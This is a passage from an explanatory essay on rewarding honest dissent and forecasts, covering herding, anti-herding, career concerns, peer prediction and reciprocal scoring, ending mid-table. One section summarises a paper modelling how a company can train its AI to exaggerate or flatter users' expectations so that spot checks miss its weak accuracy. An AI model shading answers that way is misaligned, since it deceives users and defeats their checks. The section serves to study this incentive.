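With fixed payments, almost everyone ends up watching the most important factor. The shared sum spreads people out, but with 10,000 factors, about 90 percent of them still receive almost no attention, and the group is right only about 65 percent of the time. A group spread evenly over the factors is right about 80 percent of the time. Minority rewards bring the group close to 100 percent because they draw people to whatever the majority has overlooked, until each factor gets attention in proportion to its importance.

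The simulation can't show whether minority rewards encourage reflexive contrarianism, because its voters choose what evidence to look at but always vote in line with it. Real people can vote against their evidence. Suppose eight members of a committee of nine will certainly back the supervisor's plan, and the ninth is 99 percent sure that it is sound. If the ninth member backs the plan, they earn nothing whatever happens, since they can't be right while the majority is wrong. If they oppose it, they have a 1 percent chance of a reward. Minority rewards therefore give people an incentive to oppose any majority whose vote they can predict.

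Minority rewards work better if nobody can predict the vote. Suppose three people vote in secret on a question where yes and no are equally likely, and each has a clue that is right 70 percent of the time. If the other two follow their clues, someone who follows their own earns the reward when they are right and both others are wrong, which happens 6.3 percent of the time. Voting against the clue earns it only 2.7 percent of the time. Following the clue is the better strategy, but it earns the reward so rarely that the reward would have to be large. If the group reached perfect accuracy, nobody would earn a minority reward. Simulated voters would then keep behaving the same way, but employees might stop making an effort.

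In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) study a related reward that they call feedback. When the group is wrong, people who were right gain and people who were wrong lose; otherwise nobody gains or loses. The added penalty falls on people who went along with a mistaken majority, so someone who opposes the majority on every question still never loses. Feedback therefore has the same weakness outside the simulation.

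Wang and colleagues also find a limit to such rewards. Feedback produces nearly perfect group decisions when each factor always pushes the outcome in the same direction, but it does no better than chance when factors interact, as when a product sells only if its price and quality are both high or both low. They prove that no reward can fix this if the whole group takes a single vote and each person's opinion depends linearly on one factor. In their solution, people vote in separate groups, and a second vote combines the groups' verdicts. Only people whose opinion could have tipped their own group receive feedback. On four test problems with two factors each, this method got 92 to 97 percent of decisions right.

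### When people vote in turn

Rewarding unpopular answers can work even when people hear earlier votes, but only if the rewards are the right size. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) models people who choose one after another and can go against their own evidence. If each earns a fixed reward for being right, later people tend to follow earlier ones. This makes each person more likely to be right than they would be alone, but it also makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

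Mann proposes reducing the reward for an answer each time someone gives it. If a person working alone is right with probability q, Mann would divide the reward by q/(1 − q) for every earlier person who gave the same answer. When q is two thirds, each repetition halves the reward.

Suppose two colleagues have already said yes, both following their clues, and a correct no pays $100. The table shows what the third person can expect to earn.

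| Pay for a correct yes | Clue says yes: earnings from yes / no | Clue says no: earnings from yes / no | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $89 / $11 | $67 / $33 | Always say yes |
| $25 | $22 / $11 | $17 / $33 | Follow the clue |
| $4 | $4 / $11 | $3 / $33 | Always say no |

At $100 the third person copies the others. At $4 they contradict the others even when they are 89 percent sure the others are right. Only the amount in the middle row, which follows Mann's rule, makes the vote informative.

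A firm would rarely know q exactly. In this example, any payment between $12.50 and $50 for a correct yes would keep the third person honest, so there is some room for error. But the reduction for each repeated answer has to be more exact as more people agree. Mann finds that the scheme improves the majority's accuracy over a wide range of reductions, including ones that aren't ideal. Still, a firm that can collect votes before anyone hears the others gets independent answers without setting a reduction.

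### Rivals for a promotion

A promotion rewards people for how they rank against others, so it can distort forecasts as a tournament does. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) notes that forecasters may exaggerate when the best one gets far more attention than the second best. Jin, an economist who studies security analysts, points out that an analyst who alone predicts a boom or a bust may quickly gain a better reputation, which gives analysts a reason to forecast something other than what they believe.

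With only a few candidates, however, a promotion may encourage conformity instead. Suppose the firm promotes whoever best forecasts one major decision, and settles ties by lot. If all n candidates say the supervisor is certainly right, each has a 1/n chance of promotion. A lone dissenter who says the supervisor is certainly wrong wins whenever the supervisor is wrong. Dissent therefore improves a candidate's chance only if the supervisor's error rate is above 1/n. If the error rate is 20 percent, dissenting against two rivals lowers a candidate's chance from a third to 20 percent. Against nine rivals, it doubles the chance from 10 to 20 percent, even if the candidate has no evidence against the decision.

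Over a series of decisions, who is ahead matters more. Suppose two candidates have one decision left to forecast, and one trails by 0.2 Brier points. Both believe the decision has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the leader says so. If the trailing candidate says the same, they will lose. If they put the chance at 34 percent or more, they will win if the decision turns out to be wrong, which they believe has a 20 percent chance of happening. They can't catch up if it turns out to be right, so they can win only by exaggerating their doubt. A supervisor who doesn't know about the contest may take the exaggerated forecast for a serious objection.

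Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers of data science contests reveal less on their leaderboards, partly for this reason. A firm could likewise keep running scores private until it has decided whom to promote. Two well-matched candidates who don't know who is ahead come fairly close to meeting the conditions for approximate honesty. Secrecy will help less if there are more candidates or one clear favourite.

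Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest reducing the rivalry with joint scoring rules, which give forecasters a share in one another's results while still rewarding honesty. But the payments would have to outweigh what a forecaster gains by exaggerating to win a promotion. If a promotion is worth $20,000 to Ana and depends on a single forecast, exaggerating to 91 percent is worth $12,000 to her. To deter her, the firm would have to pay about $1 million per Brier point. It would be much cheaper to base the promotion on a long record, so that no single forecast can decide it.

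## When reputation depends on looking independent

People can have a reason to contradict others even when nobody offers a bonus for dissent or a prize for the best forecast. Employers and clients can often judge people's ability only by the views they express. If contradicting a colleague looks like a sign of ability, people will go against known opinion more often than their information warrants. Economists call this anti-herding, the opposite of herding, which is following known opinion too closely.

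### Being the only one who is right

Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, model an expert who speaks after hearing another expert's report. They assume an expert is most valuable to employers when no other expert is smart. If being the only smart expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, the second may herd.

In a simplified example, yes and no start out equally likely, each expert has a clue that is right 70 percent of the time, and the first expert has said yes. If the second expert's clue also points to yes, then yes is about 84 percent likely. If it points to no, the two clues cancel out and yes is 50 percent likely. The second expert will follow the clue if being right alone is worth between 1 and about 5.4 times as much as being right together. Below that range, the second expert always agrees with the first, and above it,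 the second expert says no even when about 84 percent sure that the answer is yes.

The job market can create this reward without anyone designing it. An adviser who is the only good one available can ask for much more than one of two, because the employer has no alternative to bargain with. A firm may therefore get reflexive contrarianism even if it has never paid for dissent itself.

### People who know how good they are

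Whether managers herd can also depend on what they know about their own ability. In the model in *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers herd if they have no private knowledge of their ability and anti-herd if they have enough.

To see why self-knowledge matters, suppose a colleague who is right 70 percent of the time has said yes. Half of all managers are able and get clues that are right 90 percent of the time. The other half are mediocre, and their clues are right 60 percent of the time. An able manager whose clue points to no should contradict the colleague, because yes is then only about 21 percent likely to be right. A mediocre manager with the same clue should still say yes, because it is about 61 percent likely to be right.

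If everyone gave their best guess, only able managers would contradict the colleague, and they would do so about a third of the time. An employer who never learned the right answer would take any contradiction as proof of ability. Mediocre managers would then want to contradict the colleague too, until they did so as often as able ones. Even if they contradicted the colleague only when their own clue pointed to "no", their contradictions would be wrong 61 percent of the time.

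Experts' knowledge of their own ability helps to explain who dissents, though the experts in Effinger and Polborn's model anti-herd without it. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that stock analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger broker. Some of this boldness is probably justified, because such analysts may have better information.

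### Supervisors who reject advice

Supervisors can also be contrarian, since accepting a recommendation may make them look as if they needed it. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) finds that decision makers who want to look capable contradict their advisers' recommendations too often. Some don't consult anyone, even though the advice is free.

Advisers who expect a supervisor to reject plans too readily, in order to look independent, will misreport what they know, even if they care only about making the right decision. For example, an adviser who is 65 percent sure that a plan is sound might claim to be certain, to compensate. This exaggeration starts with the supervisor's concern for reputation, though an outsider might blame the adviser.

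Levy's results don't depend on rivalry. In an earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), supervisors and advisers don't compete for wages or a future job, and supervisors still contradict advice too often. A firm therefore can't solve this problem just by ending competition between colleagues.

Removing supervisors' concern for reputation altogether may not help either. Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, find that a decision maker who cares too much about reputation stops seeking advice, while one who cares too little is tempted to ask for it regardless of what they already know. Asking routinely can make advisers less truthful, plausibly because they can't infer from a routine request that the question is still open. In this model, a moderate concern for reputation works best.

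### Judging experts alone or side by side

Two experts who are being compared may disagree even when neither has evidence against the other's view. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts who answer a yes-or-no question at the same time. Each is either outstanding, and always right, or ordinary, and right somewhat more than half the time. The supervisor thinks one of them, the stronger expert, is more likely to be outstanding. The supervisor may or may not learn the right answer later.

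Both experts report honestly if the supervisor judges each one alone, or compares them but starts with the same opinion of both. But when their reputations differ and the truth rarely comes out, an expert with the better reputation but only ordinary ability may report the opposite of what their own clue suggests.

Suppose the supervisor thinks the stronger expert has a 90 percent chance of being outstanding and the weaker one a 50 percent chance, and an ordinary expert is right 60 percent of the time. The table shows what the supervisor will conclude without learning the answer, assuming both experts are honest. The last column gives the stronger expert's reputation as a share of their combined reputation.

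| Experts' answers | Stronger is outstanding | Weaker is outstanding | Stronger expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 93% | 62% | 60% |
| Different | 80% | 9% | 90% |

Disagreement hurts both experts' reputations, but the weaker expert's far more, because the supervisor assumes the weaker one made the mistake. If experts care about their share of the combined reputation, as they might when competing for a supervisor's attention, the stronger one benefits from disagreement. An ordinary stronger expert can expect the weaker one's answer to match their own clue 56 percent of the time. Reporting the opposite of the clue therefore makes disagreement more likely and raises the stronger expert's expected share from about 73 to 77 percent.

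Feedback removes the stronger expert's temptation to lie. If the supervisor learns the answer, an expert who was wrong is obviously ordinary, and lying lowers the stronger expert's expected share from about 41 to 27 percent. In this example, the stronger expert does best by being honest if the supervisor learns the answer more than about 21 percent of the time. This threshold is higher when the stronger expert has a better reputation.

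The incentive to sabotage a rival arises when the size of the lead in reputation matters. If the supervisor instead gave one prize to whichever expert had the better reputation, the stronger expert could win by being honest. The single-prize contests in the previous section are different, because even identical forecasters try to stand out in them.

Better information can make the problem worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) explain that a more accurate clue also helps the stronger expert predict what the weaker one will say, and so contradict it. The model assumes that outstanding experts care less than ordinary ones about how they compare with others, but it still gives a firm a reason to judge senior and junior advisers separately, especially when the firm will never learn who was right.

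People may also find other ways to look impressive. In an experiment in *If You Want My Advice* (2016), audit managers advised other auditors on accounting estimates. Wanting respect or power made advisers with more specialised knowledge less likely to contradict the person asking. Instead, these advisers gave narrower ranges, which made them look confident. But they narrowed the ranges in ways that didn't conflict with what the client's management wanted, so their confidence was unlikely to lead anyone to challenge the client.

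### When an audience prefers dissent

An audience may reward dissent at some stages of a discussion and agreement at others. Mellody's *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* examines about 6.8 million comments from 2022 on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Other users' votes on the comments show what the audience values.

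The measure of consensus combined the share of support for the leading verdict with the number of comments so far. The table compares the scores of comments opposing the leading verdict with those of comments supporting it.

| Strength of consensus | Score of dissenting comments |
|---|---|
| Very weak (2 standard deviations below average) | 9% lower |
| Weak (1 below) | 21% higher |
| Average | 30% higher |
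| Strong (1 above) | 13% higher |
| Very strong (2 above) | 22% lower |

Commenters who want votes therefore have a reason to dissent once a majority has formed, and to stop when the majority becomes overwhelming. This isn't ideal for finding mistakes, since a group may need a dissenter most when nearly everyone agrees.

The study can't show that dissent itself raised a comment's score, because dissenters may have written better arguments. Mellody also left out comments with scores below 1. The forum's rules reserve downvotes for irrelevant comments, but if some users downvoted views they disliked, the figures make dissent look more popular than it was. The comments are moral judgments, so nobody can check whether the dissenters were right.

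### How users check an AI model

AI companies also have reputations to protect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* models a company that advertises what its AI does best, and a user who wants help in a field where the AI may be less accurate. The company wants the user to believe that the AI is as accurate there as advertised. It decides in advance how the AI will turn evidence into answers, and the user knows this policy but not how accurate the AI is in that field.

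Suppose a user expects a project to take 100 days, and the AI model's evidence points to 120. Any good estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the evidence when it is more reliable. A model that is as accurate as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 97 percent and answer 119.4 days. A less accurate model might give its evidence only 30 percent, so its honest answer is 106 days.

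Honest answers from the weaker AI model therefore tend to stay close to what users already expect, which reveals that it is weak. The company can hide this by training the model to move its answers further away. The paper proves that, if users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to multiply each departure from the user's view by the same factor, which is always greater than one. If a share a of answers is checked, and the two weights are w for the weaker model and W for the advertised one, the factor k solves

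1/k − (w/W) × k = a × w × (k − 1) / (1 − W).

The left side is what the company gains by stretching the answers a little more, and the right side is what it loses when checks reveal the extra errors. With the weights in the example, the results are:

| Share of answers checked | Factor | Answer to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 110.8 days |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 107.1 days |
| All | 1.06 | 106.4 days |

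Checking reduces the exaggeration but can't eliminate it. When k is 1, exaggerating the answers very slightly gives a real boost to reputation, and the extra errors are too small to matter.

Users may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. A check hurts the weaker AI model even when it answers honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In the example, their average squared error is about 23 times that of the advertised model's answers. The company therefore benefits from giving answers that users won't check. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best with answers close to the users' own views.

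By the paper's calculation, if users check almost none of the answers they expected and close to a quarter of the surprising ones, the company's best policy is to shade about 85 percent of the model's assessments toward the user's view and exaggerate the rest. If users checked a quarter of all answers at random, the same model would exaggerate every answer.

This flattery arises even though nobody rewards agreement, so removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the incentive to flatter. The incentive is stronger when the company advertises a higher accuracy, because a check then exposes a larger shortfall. It fades when the model is nearly as accurate in the user's field as advertised. The paper proves that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

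The form of the question also affects whether a source conforms or gives bolder answers. The paper contrasts its result with a 2006 model by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which sources give yes-or-no answers and conform in order to look accurate. Suppose the right answer is yes 80 percent of the time. A perfect source says yes 80 percent of the time, but an honest source that is right 70 percent of the time says yes only 62 percent of the time, so it can look more like the perfect one by saying yes more often. When sources give numerical estimates, the weaker source has to be bolder to look like the perfect one.

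### What supervisors should check

A supervisor who double-checks only surprising reports gives subordinates a similar reason to be agreeable. Suppose 20 reports out of 100 are surprising, and the supervisor has time to check 20. If the supervisor checks only the surprising ones, a subordinate who reports what the supervisor expects is never checked. Choosing 20 at random would give every report a 20 percent chance of being checked, but would miss about 16 of the surprising ones.

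In the paper's model, if every source is honest, a surprising answer is more likely to come from an accurate source, because accurate sources give bolder answers. Users who only want a good estimate therefore have less reason to check a surprising answer than an unsurprising one. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if the harm from a mistake rises quickly enough with how surprising the answer is.

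A manager may get blamed for changing a plan by mistake but not for keeping a bad one. This manager has good reason to check reports that call for a change and accept the rest unchecked. Subordinates who worry about looking inaccurate would then do best to support existing plans. The firm could reduce the problem by holding the manager equally responsible for both mistakes.

A reasonable compromise is for supervisors to choose which reports to check before reading the conclusions, based on how much harm a mistake would do, and to check some others at random. Subordinates would still have a reason to exaggerate, as the company does when users check every answer, but in the example full checking left only 6 percent exaggeration. The result is purely theoretical and depends on the supervisor understanding how subordinates slant their reports, and real supervisors may be easier to fool.

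### Do stock analysts exaggerate?

Stock analysts are a good test of these theories because they publish forecasts under their own names, and anyone can later check those forecasts against the company's earnings. Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) describes research by Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim on recommendations for 5,714 firms from 1993 to 2005. Investors seemed to pay much more attention to recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to those that moved toward it. Jegadeesh and Kim think investors know that analysts herd and allow for it.

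If analysts reported their honest estimates, their forecasts would on average differ from the consensus by as much as actual earnings do. Analysts in I/B/E/S, a large database of analysts' forecasts, exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose honest estimate was $1.05 a share when the consensus was $1.00 would have published about $1.12.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a simpler test. It measures how often earnings fall short of forecasts above the consensus and how often they exceed forecasts below it, then averages the two shares. If analysts forecast honestly, each share should be about half. Both shares rise if analysts exaggerate and fall if they herd, so an average above 50 percent suggests anti-herding.

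Suppose 60 forecasts are above the consensus and earnings fall short of 36 of them, or 60 percent. Another 40 are below it, and earnings exceed 22 of them, or 55 percent. The average of the two rates is 57.5 percent, which looks like anti-herding, but chance alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points in a sample this small.

The researchers designed the test to allow for shared information among analysts and for industry-wide surprises. They found that analysts systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of their own information rather than herding.

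Other researchers disagree. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* examines mergers between brokers, which reduce the number of analysts covering a company for reasons that have little to do with the company. In theory, having fewer analysts should make forecasts spread out if analysts want to resemble one another, and move closer together if they want to stand out. The study finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

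Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, separated analysts' influence on each other from the effect of news they shared. For each cent that a new forecast was above another analyst's latest one, the other analyst raised theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. Moving that far toward a well-informed colleague may be sensible. Cohn and Juergens found no support for the idea that career concerns drive either herding or anti-herding.

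Some of the conflict may come from measuring different things, since an analyst can learn from colleagues and still exaggerate the remaining difference. But we can't infer a motive from the exaggeration, because analysts who overestimate their own skill will give their private information too much weight and exaggerate just as much as those who want attention.

### Economic forecasters and random error

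Researchers disagree more about forecasts of the whole economy. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, lists 20 earlier studies. Seven reported some form of herding, ten reported anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, two found both and one found neither.

Clements then applied three tests to forecasts of American inflation and output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run since 1968. At each forecast horizon, about 150 people had made enough forecasts to be included.

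- One test looks at whether people whose forecasts are above an earlier consensus later revise them downward. It suggested that about 60 percent of inflation forecasters herded, and about a third of output forecasters at the shortest horizon.
- A version of the Bernhardt test suggested that about half of the inflation forecasters and a third of the output forecasters anti-herded.
- The third test uses the earlier consensus to predict how far a forecaster's next figure will be from the newer one. It found an effect for relatively few people.

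Taken at face value, the first two results mean that many of the same people both copied the consensus and exaggerated their differences from it. Clements offers random error as a simpler explanation. Suppose everyone's evidence points to inflation of 2 percent, which is also the consensus, but one forecaster's figure comes out at 1 or 3 percent by accident. A forecast of 3 percent will usually prove too high and a forecast of 1 percent too low, so the Bernhardt test will indicate exaggeration. Each error is independent of the last, so the forecaster's next figure will be 2 percent on average. The revision test will then indicate herding, even though the forecaster paid no attention to anyone else.

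Clements shows mathematically that random error affects the first two tests in this way but not the third, which matches the results. The error could come from carelessness, but it could also come from forecasters using a poor model, giving their own information too much weight, or treating a forecast that is too low as worse than one that is too high.

If forecasters only ever see imprecise data about the economy, the third test also becomes unreliable. Clements therefore shows that the evidence for anti-herding is weak, not that forecasters never do it. The criticism may also apply less to stock analysts, who are more likely to know something that others don't.

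Researchers also seldom know what a forecaster had heard about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* avoids this problem by using an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants were told about the consensus. The study found significant anti-herding, which varied with the level of inflation. This is better evidence that people react to the consensus, though firms answering a survey have less obvious reputations to protect than professional forecasters.

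If anti-herding is real, it should make forecasts less accurate. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the Bernhardt test to forecasts of new housing construction and found anti-herding in Canada, Japan and the United States. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger. But random error would produce the same pattern, because it makes forecasts less accurate and makes forecasters look more contrarian.

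## Scoring objections when the outcome is missing

Bonuses for successful objections and proper scoring rules both need an outcome to compare with the subordinate's answer, but for many decisions that outcome is never known. A forecast may concern the next fifty years, or a policy whose effect nobody can separate from everything else that happened. And when a supervisor heeds an objection and drops a plan, nobody learns whether the plan would have failed.

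Sometimes the outcome becomes known but makes the reward worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A forecaster who will be paid at the end of the quarter does best to say zero, because they will be paid only if the firm survives.

### Comparing people with each other

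When the outcome is unknown, a firm can still score each person's answer against other people's, a method economists call peer prediction. The simplest version pays two reviewers whenever their answers match. Lehmann points out that this rewards reviewers for guessing the majority's answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid for labelling it "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other reviewer is unlikely to know the species.

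Rewarding reviewers for matching each other would discourage the good judge in the running example from objecting. Suppose two such judges review the same decision and make mistakes independently. One finds a fault and is 64 percent sure that the decision is wrong. The other will object with a probability of 70 percent if it is wrong and 10 percent if it is right, or about 48 percent overall. The first judge is therefore slightly more likely to match the second by approving the decision, despite thinking it is wrong.

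### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) pays for answers that are more common than people predicted. Each reviewer says whether the decision is wrong, and also predicts what share of the reviewers will say so. The score is

log(x / m) + the sum over both answers of [actual share × log(own prediction / actual share)].

In the first part, x is the share of reviewers who gave the same answer as this reviewer, and m is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The geometric mean of ten numbers is the tenth root of their product. The second part is a proper scoring rule for the reviewer's own prediction, and is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses this score to train a language model.

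Suppose ten reviewers like the good judge examine a plan, and four object. Each objector predicts that 48 percent will object, by the calculation above. Each of the six who approve thinks the plan has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, and so predicts that 15 percent will object. The geometric mean of the ten predictions is 24 percent for objections and 70 percent for approvals.

| Reviewer | Actual share | Mean prediction | First part | Second part | Score |
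|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 40% | 24% | 0.516 | −0.013 | 0.503 |
| Approves | 60% | 70% | −0.152 | −0.183 | −0.335 |

The objectors score higher, even though they are a minority, because objections were more common than predicted. The ten scores add up to zero, so the firm would also have to pay a fixed fee to make the work worthwhile.

Each approver would have scored higher by objecting, but they couldn't have known that beforehand. Their incentive to be honest comes from the score they can expect. The next table gives the expected value of the first part of the score in a very large group of honest reviewers. It leaves out the second part, which doesn't depend on the reviewer's answer.

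| Reviewer's own finding | Expects from objecting | Expects from approving |
|---|---|---|
| Found a fault | +0.28 | −0.41 |
| Found no fault | −0.40 | +0.04 |

A reviewer who finds a fault has reason to think that others have found it too. Reviewers who found nothing lack this evidence, and their low predictions pull down the average prediction. The reviewer who found the fault can therefore expect objections to be more common than the average prediction. Over many decisions, an honest reviewer scores +0.09 on average, one who always approves scores −0.06, and one who always objects scores −0.25.

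In a small group, however, the truth serum can give a reflexive contrarian a high score. Suppose nine reviewers approve a plan and each predicts that 1 percent will object. The tenth has no evidence against the plan but objects anyway, and predicts 10 percent. The actual share of objections is then 10 percent, far above the geometric mean prediction of about 1.3 percent, and the contrarian scores 2.07. In a group of 1,000, a lone objection would be a tenth as common as predicted, and the first part of the contrarian's score would be about −2.3.

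*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) says that Prelec's guarantee requires a large group of reviewers who hold the same beliefs before they look at the evidence and whose findings are independent given the truth. Few firms have hundreds of people reviewing the same plan. Lehmann describes later versions of Prelec's method that work with two or three people, but in at least one of them everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same answer without looking at the plan.

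In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers just tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This doesn't test the serum's formula, but it works fairly well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings, but those told that honesty would earn them the most said 47 percent. People who really gave money away donated 44 percent. But the promise is true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's assumptions are met, so a firm that relied on it could lose its employees' trust. There is some evidence for the formula itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who were shown only their scores after each question gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names.

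### Subtracting agreement due to chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a simpler payment for people who each judge many similar things. The payment rewards agreement but subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

The smallest version of this scoring method needs three decisions. Ana and Ben both review the first, Ana alone reviews the second, and Ben alone reviews the third. The firm gives Ana a point if she and Ben give the same answer on the first decision, and takes a point away if her answer on the second matches his on the third. That second match can't come from both of them noticing the same fault, because they reviewed different decisions.

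With more decisions, the firm can use the share of other decisions that each person objects to. If these shares are a for Ana and b for Ben, Ana's reward is

agreement on shared decisions − [a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)].

If Ana and Ben both always approve, or both always object, they agree 100 percent of the time, but chance alone would give the same rate, so both earn nothing. The table shows what Ana earns on average if Ben is an honest reviewer who objects to 22 percent of decisions.

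| Ana's policy | Agreement with Ben | Expected by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Always objects | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Studies and reports honestly | 77.2% | 65.7% | 0.115 |

Ana agrees with Ben slightly less often by studying the decisions than by approving them all, yet only studying pays. If two equally good reviewers object to a share h of the wrong decisions and f of the right ones, and the error rate is e, each earns

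2 × e × (1 − e) × (h − f)²

per decision. The reward therefore depends on the gap between h and f, which is also what makes objections informative.

The correction fails if reviewers can agree by using something other than the evidence. Suppose that, at the firm with 50 routine decisions and 50 novel ones, Ana and Ben both object to every novel decision and approve every routine one. They always agree, while chance would give only 50 percent agreement, so each earns 0.5 per decision, more than four times what honest work brings. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule this out by assuming that reviewers can't tell the tasks apart before studying them. A firm could come closer to meeting that assumption by calculating chance agreement separately for routine and novel decisions, which would reduce the reward for this trick to zero.

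Reviewers could also use the supervisor's opinion as a shortcut. If the firm asks them whether each project will succeed, two reviewers who guess the supervisor's answer and repeat it will agree more often than chance predicts. The firm can prevent this by converting their answers into agreement or disagreement with the supervisor before scoring them. Someone who always repeats the supervisor's view, or always opposes it, then gives the same answer every time and earns nothing.

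### When everyone reports the opposite

Ana and Ben can earn as much by both reporting the opposite of what they believe. They then object to 78 percent of decisions instead of 22 percent. But they agree as often as before, and the agreement expected by chance is also the same, so each still earns 0.115 per decision. The truth serum has the same weakness, because swapping the two answers throughout leaves every score unchanged. Without outside evidence, comparing the reports with each other cannot show which set is honest.

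Dasgupta and Ghosh call the strategy "unnatural" and "risky". One person who inverts their answers among honest colleagues loses 0.115 per decision instead of gaining it. In this example, inverting helps only someone who expects to meet more inverters than honest reviewers, so people would have to coordinate. That is difficult if the firm doesn't tell them whose answers it will compare with theirs.

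Auditing ten decisions would also usually be enough to tell a group of honest reviewers from a group of inverters, because in the running example an honest reviewer is right about 86 percent of the time and an inverter about 14 percent. The firm could then reverse the inverters' reports without losing any information. It could also pay for accuracy on the audited decisions. At $100 per point of agreement, an honest person surrounded by inverters earns $23 less per decision than they do. If the firm audited one decision in ten, a payment of more than $320 for each correct answer would make up the difference.

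Laziness is a more realistic danger than inversion, since reviewers who all approve everything earn nothing but do no work. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that a few trusted people who always report honestly are enough to prevent this, because anyone who might be compared with one of them can earn something by working. The firm doesn't have to know who they are. But the payments may have to be large. If a reviewer has a one in ten chance of being compared with a trusted colleague and everyone else is idle, working earns about 0.0115 points per decision. To cover $5 of effort, each point would have to be worth about $430.

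Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple, repeated game based on an earlier form of peer prediction that doesn't subtract chance agreement. Lehmann reports that the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people on fixed pay were more honest. The game favoured fixed pay, because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of these mechanisms and doesn't yet recommend using them, because the evidence that they work is "sparse and weak".

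A firm that can find out the truth about even a few decisions doesn't need to rely on agreement. A proper scoring rule keeps people honest when only some forecasts will be checked, as long as nobody can predict which ones. A firm that checks 5 percent at random can multiply the payments for those by 20 to keep the average reward unchanged. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful for very large numbers of small tasks, such as labelling images, but that concern is weaker for a firm with 100 important decisions a year.

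### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate panels of people with good forecasting records to forecast questions that nobody will be able to check. Each forecaster predicts the other panel's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If forecasters expect the other panel to work hard and estimate the truth well, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

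Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another panel gives them a reason to leave out evidence that only they have. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure report that raises the chance of a plan's failure from 30 to 60 percent. If the other panel hasn't seen it, the forecaster scores best by saying 30. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. With ten people it is 35 percent, so a small firm using this method would often discourage warnings it wants to hear.

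Their first study tested the method on questions with known answers. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups and asked them ten questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group expected to be judged by accuracy, one expected to be judged by closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and one did not expect to be judged. The table shows each group's median error relative to the average in the group with no incentive for accuracy. Lower numbers are better.

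| Group | Error of central estimate | Error over the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcome on the main measure and slightly but significantly worse on the other. The result is encouraging, but as Lehmann notes, the participants were predicting people they knew to be better forecasters than themselves, so they had good reason to treat the panel's view as a stand-in for the truth. Two panels of ordinary colleagues would have less reason to treat each other's views that way.

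In the second study, two panels of experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The panels ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but that doesn't prove that either was right. The forecasters' median estimate for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 7 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small on average.

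### When the supervisor heeds the objection

If a supervisor cancels a plan because a subordinate objected, the firm never learns whether the plan would have worked. It still has to decide how the objection should affect the subordinate's bonus.

Suppose the supervisor accepts 11 of the good judge's 14 sound objections and 2 of the 8 mistaken ones, and overrules the other 9. The firm pays $100 for each objection that proves right and deducts $50 for each one that proves wrong.

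| Treatment of the 13 heeded objections | Counted as right | Counted as wrong | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
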